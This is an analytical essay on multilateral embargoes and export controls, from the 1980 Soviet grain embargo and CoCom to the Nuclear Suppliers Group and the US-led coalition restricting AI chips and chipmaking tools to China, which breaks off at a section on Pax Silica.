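On 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cancelled sales of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union. The US government had approved those sales in October 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*. Carter still allowed the sale of the 8 million tonnes a year that the Soviet Union could buy without special permission under a five-year agreement. The embargo was aimed at Soviet livestock, which needed imported feed after a disastrous harvest.

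Eight days later the other big exporters met American officials. None agreed to sell less than before, but they said they would not replace the missing American grain, according to the CIA's *USSR: Adjusting to the US Grain Embargo* (1981). Argentina soon made clear that it would not cooperate. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) recounts that the Soviet Union had offered it 25% above the market price. Later that year Argentina agreed to supply 22.5 million tonnes of corn, sorghum and soybeans between 1981 and 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*.

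The other exporters had promised to keep their exports at "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant at least as much as in any previous year. The United States then signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia saw as a breach of the US promise not to take over their traditional markets while they limited their exports.

Before the embargo, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to import about 36 million tonnes of grain in the year to September 1980, including 26 million from the United States. It received nearly 28 million in total. Other suppliers sent 19 million tonnes instead of the expected 10 million, which made up for about half of the cancelled American grain.

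Drezner writes that Soviet imports reached a record 31 million tonnes in 1980. That figure makes the embargo look useless, but it probably covers July 1979 to June 1980 and so includes large American shipments that arrived before the embargo. The CIA complained that journalists were making the same mistake. Even in those twelve months, imports were 6 million tonnes below the CIA's earlier forecast.

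Soviet ports also limited how much grain could come from other suppliers. Argentina's harbours are shallow, so it took about twice as many ships to carry the same amount of grain from there as from the United States, and the extra ships caused queues. A buyer can therefore find a new supplier and still be unable to handle the deliveries.

The 1980 US grain embargo would have cut Soviet animal feed by about 8% if the Soviet Union had had no reserves, but it used up stocks and limited the fall to 2%. Meat production fell by 3% in 1980, whereas the CIA's forecast from before the embargo had shown no drop. The CIA expected the effect to fade in the second year, with grain imports rising to 34 million tonnes, the most the ports could handle.

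American farmers resented the embargo from the start. Peterson, in *Effects of 1980 Grain Embargo Echo Through the Years*, recalls wheat growers listening to Carter's announcement in disbelief. Some months earlier, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had dismissed the idea of a grain embargo as "shooting oneself in the foot", according to Baking Business. The government spent about $2.2 billion compensating for the lost sales. An economist quoted by Agri-Pulse thinks the government's support probably left farmers better off in the medium term. Even so, Ronald Reagan promised during the election campaign to end the embargo. He did so in April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989.

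The embargo therefore partly failed the first test, barely passed the second and third, and completely failed the fourth. It may also have permanently lost American farmers some customers. US corn and wheat exports never really regained their earlier volumes, according to FERN. But farmdoc daily (2018) notes that this was the fourth time in seven years that Washington had stopped farm exports, and suggests that the four interruptions together did more harm than any one of them.

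### How often sanctions succeed

Three famous cases could be unrepresentative. The best-known attempt to count all uses of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition lists 115 cases since 1914, including trade bans and aid cuts, and counts 40 (about a third) as successes. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the list to 174 cases.

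*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and another for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two and counts 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success if the sanctioning country got only part of what it wanted and sanctions made a "modest" contribution.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, applied a stricter rule. A case counted as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. Just five of the 40 successes met this rule.

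| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigerian troops conquered Biafra |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | Arab oil embargo, 1973 |
| It was a trade dispute | 6 | France sought compensation from Tunisia for seized property |
| The evidence cannot settle it | 3 | South Africa strangled Lesotho's economy and also raided it |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | India partly closed its border with Nepal |

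Pape's five successes are 4% of the original list, or 6% after he removes 30 cases that do not belong in it. Most of the gap between Hufbauer and colleagues' success rate of a third and Pape's of about 5% comes from cases that also involved force. Hufbauer and colleagues count a case as a success if sanctions helped, while Pape counts it only if sanctions would have worked alone. Pape's rule probably excludes some cases in which sanctions made a real difference alongside military pressure. But his figure is more useful to a government considering an embargo as an alternative to war, which needs to know how often embargoes work without war.

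Pape also leaves out campaigns that only try to weaken an enemy's armed forces, so the 5% success rate applies only to coercion. Hufbauer and colleagues include such campaigns and count two successes in ten. Both were against Germany and its allies in the world wars, and armies decided those wars.

Greater economic damage does not reliably produce more concessions. Pape found no significant link between a target's economic loss and the outcome. Sanctions cost Iraq 48% of its national output for over five years, yet it did not give in. Drezner found such a link, but he used the original success scores, which Pape rejects. Sanctions that worked or may have worked usually did so quickly, after 14 months on average in Pape's recount.

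The newer Global Sanctions Database gives a more favourable picture. In its data, governments at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%, The New York Times (2022) reported. These figures rely on official statements about whether a goal was met, and governments like to announce that their policies worked. Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, two of the economists behind the database, acknowledge that judging success is partly subjective.

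### Threats that work leave no embargo

All these counts miss some successes. If a target gives in to a threat, the holder has no reason to impose an embargo, so the case never appears in a list of embargoes. Suppose holders threaten 100 countries and 40 give in. The holders then impose embargoes on the other 60, which had already decided to resist, and 12 of those give in. A researcher who counts embargoes finds a success rate of 20%, while one who counts threats finds 52%.

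The few successes Pape counts include a case of this kind. In 1979 a new Canadian government planned to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem, and the Arab League threatened economic retaliation. Canada kept the embassy in Tel Aviv. The 1973 oil embargo, which made much larger demands, had won much less.

Researchers have since built a database called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which includes threats that were never carried out. The New York Times reports that success rates are higher when these threats are included. Those rates may be too high, because governments can quietly drop threats that fail, and researchers can easily miss them. The rates can also be too low, because no database can record a country that avoids a dispute for fear of losing supplies, as Germany may have done while it depended on Russian gas.

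A supplier deciding whether to threaten an embargo should consider how often threats have won concessions. Once the target has refused, the success rate for embargoes, which is lower, is the better guide.

### Why larger coalitions can do worse

Drezner cites at least four studies in which the successful cases had the least international cooperation, although adding members to an embargo ought to strengthen it by leaving the target fewer places to buy. To find out why, Drezner analysed 110 cases from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's list.

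Drezner found no support for two possible explanations. The first is that governments look for allies mainly in their hardest disputes, where any sanctions would probably fail. But large coalitions were no more common in disputes over territory or between enemies. The second is that a country recruits allies by appealing to a principle, such as respect for borders, and then cannot accept a compromise that violates it. But sanctions over violated sovereignty lasted no longer than others.

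The remaining explanation is poor enforcement. Smuggling by private companies cannot be the main problem, because larger coalitions did more damage even though they won less. The average target lost about 1% of its national output when a country acted alone and 3.6% when it had significant help. Drezner argues that targets expect some governments to change their minds, so they wait for the coalition to collapse. Drezner's main example is the grain embargo, in which Argentina's profitable sales encouraged the other exporters to sell more, and the United States eventually gave up too. In the terms used earlier, this is an assurance problem in which each defection makes the next more likely.

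When an international organisation supports sanctions, closer cooperation between the countries imposing them is associated with larger concessions. Drezner's statistical model gives each case a score that rises with the chance of larger concessions. Each step up a four-point scale of cooperation raises this score by 0.32 if an organisation is involved but lowers it by 0.59 if none is. Drezner thinks that organisations help mostly by reassuring members that the others will stay, and seldom by punishing those that leave. They can also arrange payments to countries that the sanctions hurt badly, as those on Iraq hurt Jordan and Turkey. And they help leaders to resist lobbying at home, because a government that drops out damages an organisation it needs for other purposes.

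The evidence for this is fairly thin. Only 10 of the 110 cases involved significant cooperation, and an organisation supported the sanctions in only 24. Using the TIES data, Bapat and Morgan (2009) found that, contrary to Drezner, sanctions by several countries work more often than sanctions by one. They agreed with Drezner that the result depends partly on whether an international institution is involved. It is therefore doubtful that a loose coalition does worse than a single country, but both sets of data support the value of institutions.

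In *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the political scientist Bryan Early argues that a small body such as the European Union should get far more cooperation from its members than the United Nations can.

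## Have groups of suppliers kept a technology from their rivals?

Denial, unlike coercion, doesn't require the target to concede anything. A government that keeps fast computers from a rival's army has what it wanted, even if the rival never changes a policy. Drug makers had a similar aim when they stopped supplying American prisons with drugs for executions.

Few technologies stay secret forever, so the usual measure of denial is how many years it delays the target. Denial can fail because the technology leaks through smugglers, spies or a supplier that sells to the target, or because the target develops its own version. A leak does less harm if the holders keep improving their technology, since whatever the target obtains is soon out of date.

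### CoCom's rules and quarrels

The longest attempt by a group of countries to withhold technology from rivals was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It began work in January 1950 with seven Western members and had 15 by 1953. In September 1987 the Reagan administration described the aim as protecting the West's "qualitative technology edge" in weapons (Reagan Library, 1987).

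CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), says the members probably never wrote their agreement down. US aid held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with the East, and a later US law called for ending aid to any country that shipped banned goods. The US never cut off aid under that law, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

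CoCom members argued mostly about goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines, and rarely about weapons or nuclear materials. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as European governments pushed for more trade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China, argues that control regimes expand over time and so become harder to enforce. The length of the list doesn't show this expansion, at least up to 1976, when it had 149 items. But a single item can cover a whole class of machines, so the count is a rough measure of how much was controlled.

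Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item, but could also stop the group from listing something new. Vetoes were rare. In 1977 members made 1,087 requests for exceptions and the group rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those. It was the strictest member, but it also made about two fifths of the requests, mostly because its firms led the world in computers. These figures probably make CoCom look laxer than it was, since a government had little reason to submit a request it expected to lose. Some governments also avoided the committee and settled difficult cases privately.

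*CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno 1990) explains that American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than their allies did. French officials suspected that some CoCom members blocked a sale only until their own companies had a competing product. They also resented having to ask Washington for permission to resell American-made equipment. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French company eventually got the contract.

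CoCom nevertheless lasted until March 1994, far longer than most of the cartels described earlier. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* treats it as a case of effective cooperation. The German, French and Japanese officials whom the OTA interviewed complained about American delays but still wanted the organisation to exist. None of them wanted to arm the Soviet Union, and Japan found the list a convenient excuse for refusing when a communist neighbour asked for something sensitive. CoCom may also have survived because, like OPEC, it seldom asked its members for a large sacrifice. Once the Soviet threat had gone, the members replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which no member can veto another's sales.

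### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s the Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines, which needed very precisely cut propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the Soviet Union got the machines to cut them. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold a Soviet trade agency four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. CoCom banned machines that could move along three or more axes independently. These could move along nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they had only two axes, and Kongsberg said its controllers were for the simpler model. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, in 1983.

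The Japanese and Norwegian governments had kept the agreement, but companies had deceived them. The sale became public only in 1987. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading firm reported it to CoCom, and by another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, several times the value of the two sales. A court convicted the company and two executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 the US Congress passed a law barring foreign firms convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) suggests that heavier penalties and better licensing made illegal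 sales rarer, though nobody had precise figures.

Toshiba Machine was one of several companies that sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers. If so, stopping the Japanese sale would have achieved less than critics of the sale assumed. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too widely to show how much stopping the sale would have achieved.

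The case does show why a small leak is sometimes serious, since eight milling machines can cut propellers for a whole fleet. The National Academies' 1987 *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* argues that losing a few units of most products has little military effect, because the buyer can use them but usually can't copy them. It makes an exception for "keystone equipment", which makes other goods.

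### How much did controls slow Soviet computing?

Soviet computers were years behind American ones throughout the later Cold War. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag at three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and about ten for magnetic disks. Production was even further behind. The CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world. In 1990 the National Academies still found a lag of at least five to ten years in most key technologies.

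The lag alone is not evidence that CoCom worked, because the Soviet Union might have fallen behind anyway. Goodman (1979) gives good reasons to think so in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. In 1951, when CoCom's list was close to its longest, Soviet engineers completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, only two years after Britain's. The gap widened over the next 15 years, as the list got shorter.

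Goodman blames much of the Soviet lag in computing on Soviet choices. Soviet leaders saw little need for general-purpose computers and kept their specialists away from foreign colleagues. Knowledge of the transistor had spread quickly in the West, but the M-20, a computer used by the Soviet armed forces, ran on vacuum tubes, and a transistor version did not appear until late 1964. The Soviet bloc later copied the design of IBM's System/360 to run IBM's software, which was too widely available to keep secret. The copying took as long as IBM had needed to develop the original.

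Many Soviet organisations couldn't make good use of the computers they had. Repairing or replacing a faulty part could take a year. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, a computer in a room without air conditioning kept overheating and ran for three hours a day instead of the planned 15. The CIA also attributed the Soviet lag mostly to domestic causes, including rigid planning, secrecy and managers who had no reason to take risks.

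Even buying a complete factory didn't always help. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that could make 120 million bits of a specialised computer memory a year. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. Advanced manufacturing also depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skills that people learn by doing a job and can't easily write down. The National Academies point out that American companies needed great care and a lot of time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories, even with full access to the plans.

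CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from obtaining controlled goods. Papers that a KGB officer gave to France in 1981 indicate that Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviet authorities estimated that about 70% of the items were under export controls. Soviet officials may have exaggerated their success, but one West German smuggler ran more than 75 front companies. The National Academies suspect that acquiring Western technology this way may have kept Soviet industry behind by tying it to old Western designs.

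The controls probably still lengthened the lag. The CIA judged that complete factories or detailed production methods from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily, and CoCom made these harder to buy. But nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the five-to-ten-year lag CoCom caused, and most of the evidence suggests that Soviet institutions were the larger cause.

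The Soviet armed forces had first claim on the best equipment and suffered least from the shortage. The CIA thought the country had enough computers for its most important projects, and many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. The shortage hurt civilian industry more, although CoCom was mainly concerned with the military.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were enemies but did not want more countries to have the bomb. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

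The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the group extended the guidelines to goods with both nuclear and other uses. It also agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under international inspection, except the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The group decides by consensus, but each government issues its own export licences, and nobody can force a government to refuse one.

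India would not accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, so it had great difficulty buying foreign reactors and fuel. Its power stations were short of uranium by the 2000s, but it had still been able to test nuclear weapons again in 1998. As in the Soviet Union, withholding supplies seems to have hurt the civilian economy more than the military programme.

The United States then changed its mind about India, which it wanted as a partner, and asked the group for an exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected. Any of them could have blocked the exception, but they gave way under intense American pressure, and the group approved it on 6 September 2008. A small country's veto is worth much less when the largest member wants something badly. China later went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which doesn't accept full inspections either. China argued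 that it had made the deal before it joined the group in 2004.

### Can countries build centrifuges without imports?

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The United States was trying to deny centrifuges to other countries by 1954, when US occupation authorities in West Germany stopped Brazil from buying some, according to the National Security Archive.

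*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that withholding centrifuge technology can no longer work. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries managed it with very modest staff and equipment. Kemp says technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, which would mean the suppliers' lead lasted only about 10 to 20 years. The design had stayed the same while ordinary engineering skills improved around the world.

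The best-known recent programmes seem to contradict this. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* finds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Iran obtained its first designs and parts in 1987 but didn't start enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Export controls may explain some of this 19-year gap, though Iran also suspended the work for part of 2003–2006 under diplomatic pressure.

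However, a government that buys parts may just be in a hurry. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which judged that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. Programmes that rely on imports are also easier to discover, so they may be overrepresented among the known cases. Both sides can therefore be largely right. Controls can delay a country that would rather buy parts than learn to make them, but they are unlikely to stop one that is willing to take longer.

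### Are chips easier to withhold than nuclear goods?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement to sell advanced AI chips only to countries that meet safety standards. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to monitor and secure than the nuclear one because it is more concentrated. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

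Suppose that each manufacturer of a good has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, and that a single defector could supply the target.

| Manufacturers of the good | Chance that all of them comply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 59 | 5% |

The difference is large, but the calculation exaggerates it. Manufacturers in the same country need licences from the same government, so 59 companies in ten countries depend on about ten decisions. Chips still have the advantage by this measure, since Belfield counts only five places that matter: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

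The target may also be able to do without a good, however few companies make it. If Kemp is right, a country can build a simple centrifuge without any of the controlled items, so it would hardly matter if each had only one maker. Belfield's conclusion therefore depends more on how hard chipmaking is to learn. The evidence supports Belfield on this point. EUV machines require skills that engineers acquire only on the job, and several near-monopolies in the chip industry have lasted even though their high profits should attract competitors. But a government that has lost access to chips has a stronger motive to compete than an ordinary company, and it may be willing to lose money for many years.

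Having few suppliers helps much less once the chips have left the factory. Even if only three companies make a component, thousands of customers own the finished chips and could resell them. The Soviet Union got many of its Western computers from buyers who resold them. However, while a small centrifuge plant can make enough uranium for a few bombs, training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and Belfield expects random audits to catch diversion on that scale.

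Denying chips also differs from denying centrifuges in what counts as success. A centrifuge of 1960s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so a country that learns to build one has what it wanted. A country that wants to match the best AI has to catch up with suppliers who keep improving their chips, as the Soviet computer industry had to. But if the aim of denying chips is to prevent one particular use of AI, such as designing a weapon, the target only has to reach a fixed level of ability, however much chips improve elsewhere.

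## Has the coalition restricting chips and chipmaking tools to China held together?

All five places that Belfield counts as decisive for AI chips (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) now restrict some of what China can buy. They have never signed a joint agreement, and they lack the committee and common list that CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, had. The United States decides what to keep from China, then persuades or compels the others to follow.

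The first test of success is whether the members keep the agreement, and the record is mixed. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and the allies have expanded their lists of controlled tools. But the allies have usually acted months later than the United States wanted, and in December 2025 the United States itself cleared sales to China of a powerful AI chip of the kind it had been trying to deny.

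The governments could not impose these restrictions through the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. CSIS notes that the arrangement includes Russia, may not single out any country, and can take up to three years to add an item to its control list. Each government has therefore had to use its own export laws.

### The controls, step by step

In 2019 ASML was preparing to ship its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. US officials raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse.

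In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and 11 types of American chipmaking equipment. This put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, Lam Research most of all, because their Dutch and Japanese rivals could still sell there. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, said allies had asked whether Washington had "skin in the game", and he called the new rules a down payment. That fits Lisa Martin's finding that a leader recruits others by first accepting a visible loss. But Dylan, who interviewed former officials on both sides, says Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it had also expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking.

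President Biden raised the subject with Rutte in January 2023, and later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch to limit sales of DUV immersion machines. Neither side published it. Japan was reportedly part of the deal too.

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | 11 types of American tools, advanced AI chips, American help for advanced Chinese chip factories |
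| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's best DUV immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) |
| October 2023 | United States | Two older ASML models (NXT:1970i and 1980i) bound for advanced factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two older models, now under Dutch licence |
| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory, foreign tools containing American chips, 140 more companies |

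The rules separate ASML's models by *overlay*, the error in aligning a new circuit pattern with the last one. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. The American rule that October covered those between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says the American rule affects only a limited number of advanced plants.

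Washington imposed that last rule without Dutch consent. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what it meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to satisfy two licensing offices at once, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Eleven months later the Dutch adopted the American limits, and in return the United States gave up its claim over the two models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called the switch a technical change that would not affect the company's sales forecasts.

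### How the foreign direct product rule changes the bargain

American export law can apply to a product made abroad in two ways. Under the first, the exporter needs an American licence if American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value. In October 2023, Washington cut that share to zero for the two older DUV machines, so a single American part was enough to require a licence.

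The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how the product was made. It can cover a machine or chip with no American parts if it was made using American software or technology, or in a factory whose main equipment was made using them. The Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that year. The December 2024 version exempted direct exports of chipmaking tools from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

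Coalition members can ordinarily choose whether to sell or withhold, but a US ally may lose the sales whatever it decides, because Washington can impose the controls itself. Suppose a country would lose 5 by withholding, and another 1 if Washington rather than its own officials decided its companies' licences. If it refuses to join, it loses nothing if Washington backs down and 6 if Washington imposes the controls. Joining is therefore better only if the chance of imposition is above 5/6, or about 83%, so a vague threat achieves little. Once Washington has imposed the controls, the sales are lost either way, and the ally gains 1 by adopting the same controls and taking back the licensing decisions, as the Dutch did in September 2024.

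The choice also depends on how China retaliates. Its ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that siding with Washington would have consequences. If China punishes only countries that join willingly, and the loss from that punishment is more than 1, the country in the example should wait for Washington to force it to join. Dylan suggests that the October 2023 rule did protect the Dutch from retaliation, because they could say they had no choice.

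The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued voluntary cooperation with allies. Some officials also feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would weaken the rule in later disputes. Several of those interviewed now think they should have moved faster.

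Dutch officials say they share the security concern, but few people think they would have acted as soon on their own. A former US official told Dylan that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Even when every necessary country has formally joined, a coalition like this can depend heavily on pressure from one member.

### ASML's sales during the 2023 licence window

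The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, published the rule on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. It then licensed ASML to keep shipping the newly restricted machines to China until the end of the year, as the company confirmed to Global Times in *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023). Nearly a year passed between the January understanding and the date deliveries were supposed to stop.

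Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

American officials objected once they saw the numbers. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive in November. The Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two of ASML's best models shortly before the licence was due to expire. ASML said the revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers. By then, those customers expected to get no more licences from 1 January, according to ThePrint (2024).

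It is unclear whether this was defection. ASML had Dutch licences for the restricted machines, and the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. Some of the 37 machines may also have been older models that needed no Dutch licence. But one former US official recalled that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced", and the scale of the shipments surprised even the Dutch government. The two sides seem to have understood the agreement differently, which is a predictable risk when nobody publishes the terms. The Americans appear to have found out in much the same way as Stigler's cartel members, who had to infer cheating from sales figures.

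The annual figures show a longer rise in China's share of ASML's sales. Reports mix up total sales with machine sales, which exclude servicing. Dylan and Caixin Global give China's share of total sales up to 2024, and Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) gives it for 2025 and 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives the figures for machine sales in 2022 and 2024. The 33% that IO+ reports as China's share of revenue in 2025 is probably also a share of machine sales alone.

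| Year | China's share of ASML's total sales | Share of machine sales | Share of DUV immersion machine sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 15% | 26% |
| 2023 | 29% | – | 45% |
| 2024 | 36% | 40% | 70% |
| 2025 | 29% | 33% | – |
| 2026 | about 20% (forecast) | – | – |

China's share of ASML's sales peaked in 2024, after the licence window had closed. Those sales must have been mostly of machines that the rules still allowed, so they are evidence of a narrow agreement rather than of cheating. The share then fell faster than sales to China did, because ASML's total sales grew by 15.6% in 2025, to €32.7 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Sales to China fell only from about €10.2 billion to €9.5 billion.

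### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan has acted much as the Netherlands has. It imposed its 2023 controls under a 1949 foreign trade law, but it can put a foreign company on its list of restricted buyers only if the company has links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. CSIS compared the allies' laws in 2025 and found that, unlike the United States, no ally had publicly restricted sales to China's AI and chip companies by name. CSIS attributes this partly to weak legal powers, but also to how many enforcement staff the allies have and how willing they are to act.

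South Korea's main contribution is memory. In December 2024, the United States used the foreign direct product rule to apply its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to SK Hynix and Samsung, which secured South Korea's participation without a South Korean law. Both companies also own memory factories in China that depend on American tools. The United States still lets those factories import the tools, but at the start of 2026 it replaced open-ended permission with yearly approval, which gives it further leverage over both companies.

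Taiwan has voluntarily moved closer to the American position. CSIS already counted it as a partial exception among the allies, because some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to supply them. Before that, in 2024, there was a serious leak when a processor that TSMC had made for another customer turned up inside a Huawei AI chip. Washington responded to the leak in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to check more carefully who their chips are for.

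### The leader's own departures

The United States has also loosened its own controls. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, controlled the *weights* of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Eighteen close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could still buy chips freely. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The withdrawal removed a limit on chip sales to countries through which chips might reach China. It did not permit any sale to China itself, so it hardly breached the understanding with the allies.

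Later in 2025 President Trump agreed to a one-year suspension of a new rule extending restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their affiliates. In December the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports. Officials decide case by case on applications to sell the chip there. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell, which Trump has said China should not have.

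The fee also matters for the coalition, because a government that takes a quarter of the price of each chip earns more when it allows more sales. Its allies can fairly ask whether it is still restricting sales for the sake of security. A similar move in a cartel would be the largest member announcing that it will exceed its quota and keep part of the proceeds.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports European critics' complaint that American companies keep getting exemptions while Washington demands more restraint from ASML. American toolmakers had long complained that their Dutch and Japanese competitors faced looser restrictions than they did. Each side is right about part of the supply chain. The Europeans' case has weakened a little now that Nvidia no longer sells the H200 in China, though Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less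 advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026.

Congress is trying to make such exceptions harder to grant. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. Both are due to go into the same defence package as the MATCH Act. Support grew after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China.

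### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration by the United States and partner countries on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. The declaration is not binding and does not specify which machines a member must withhold.

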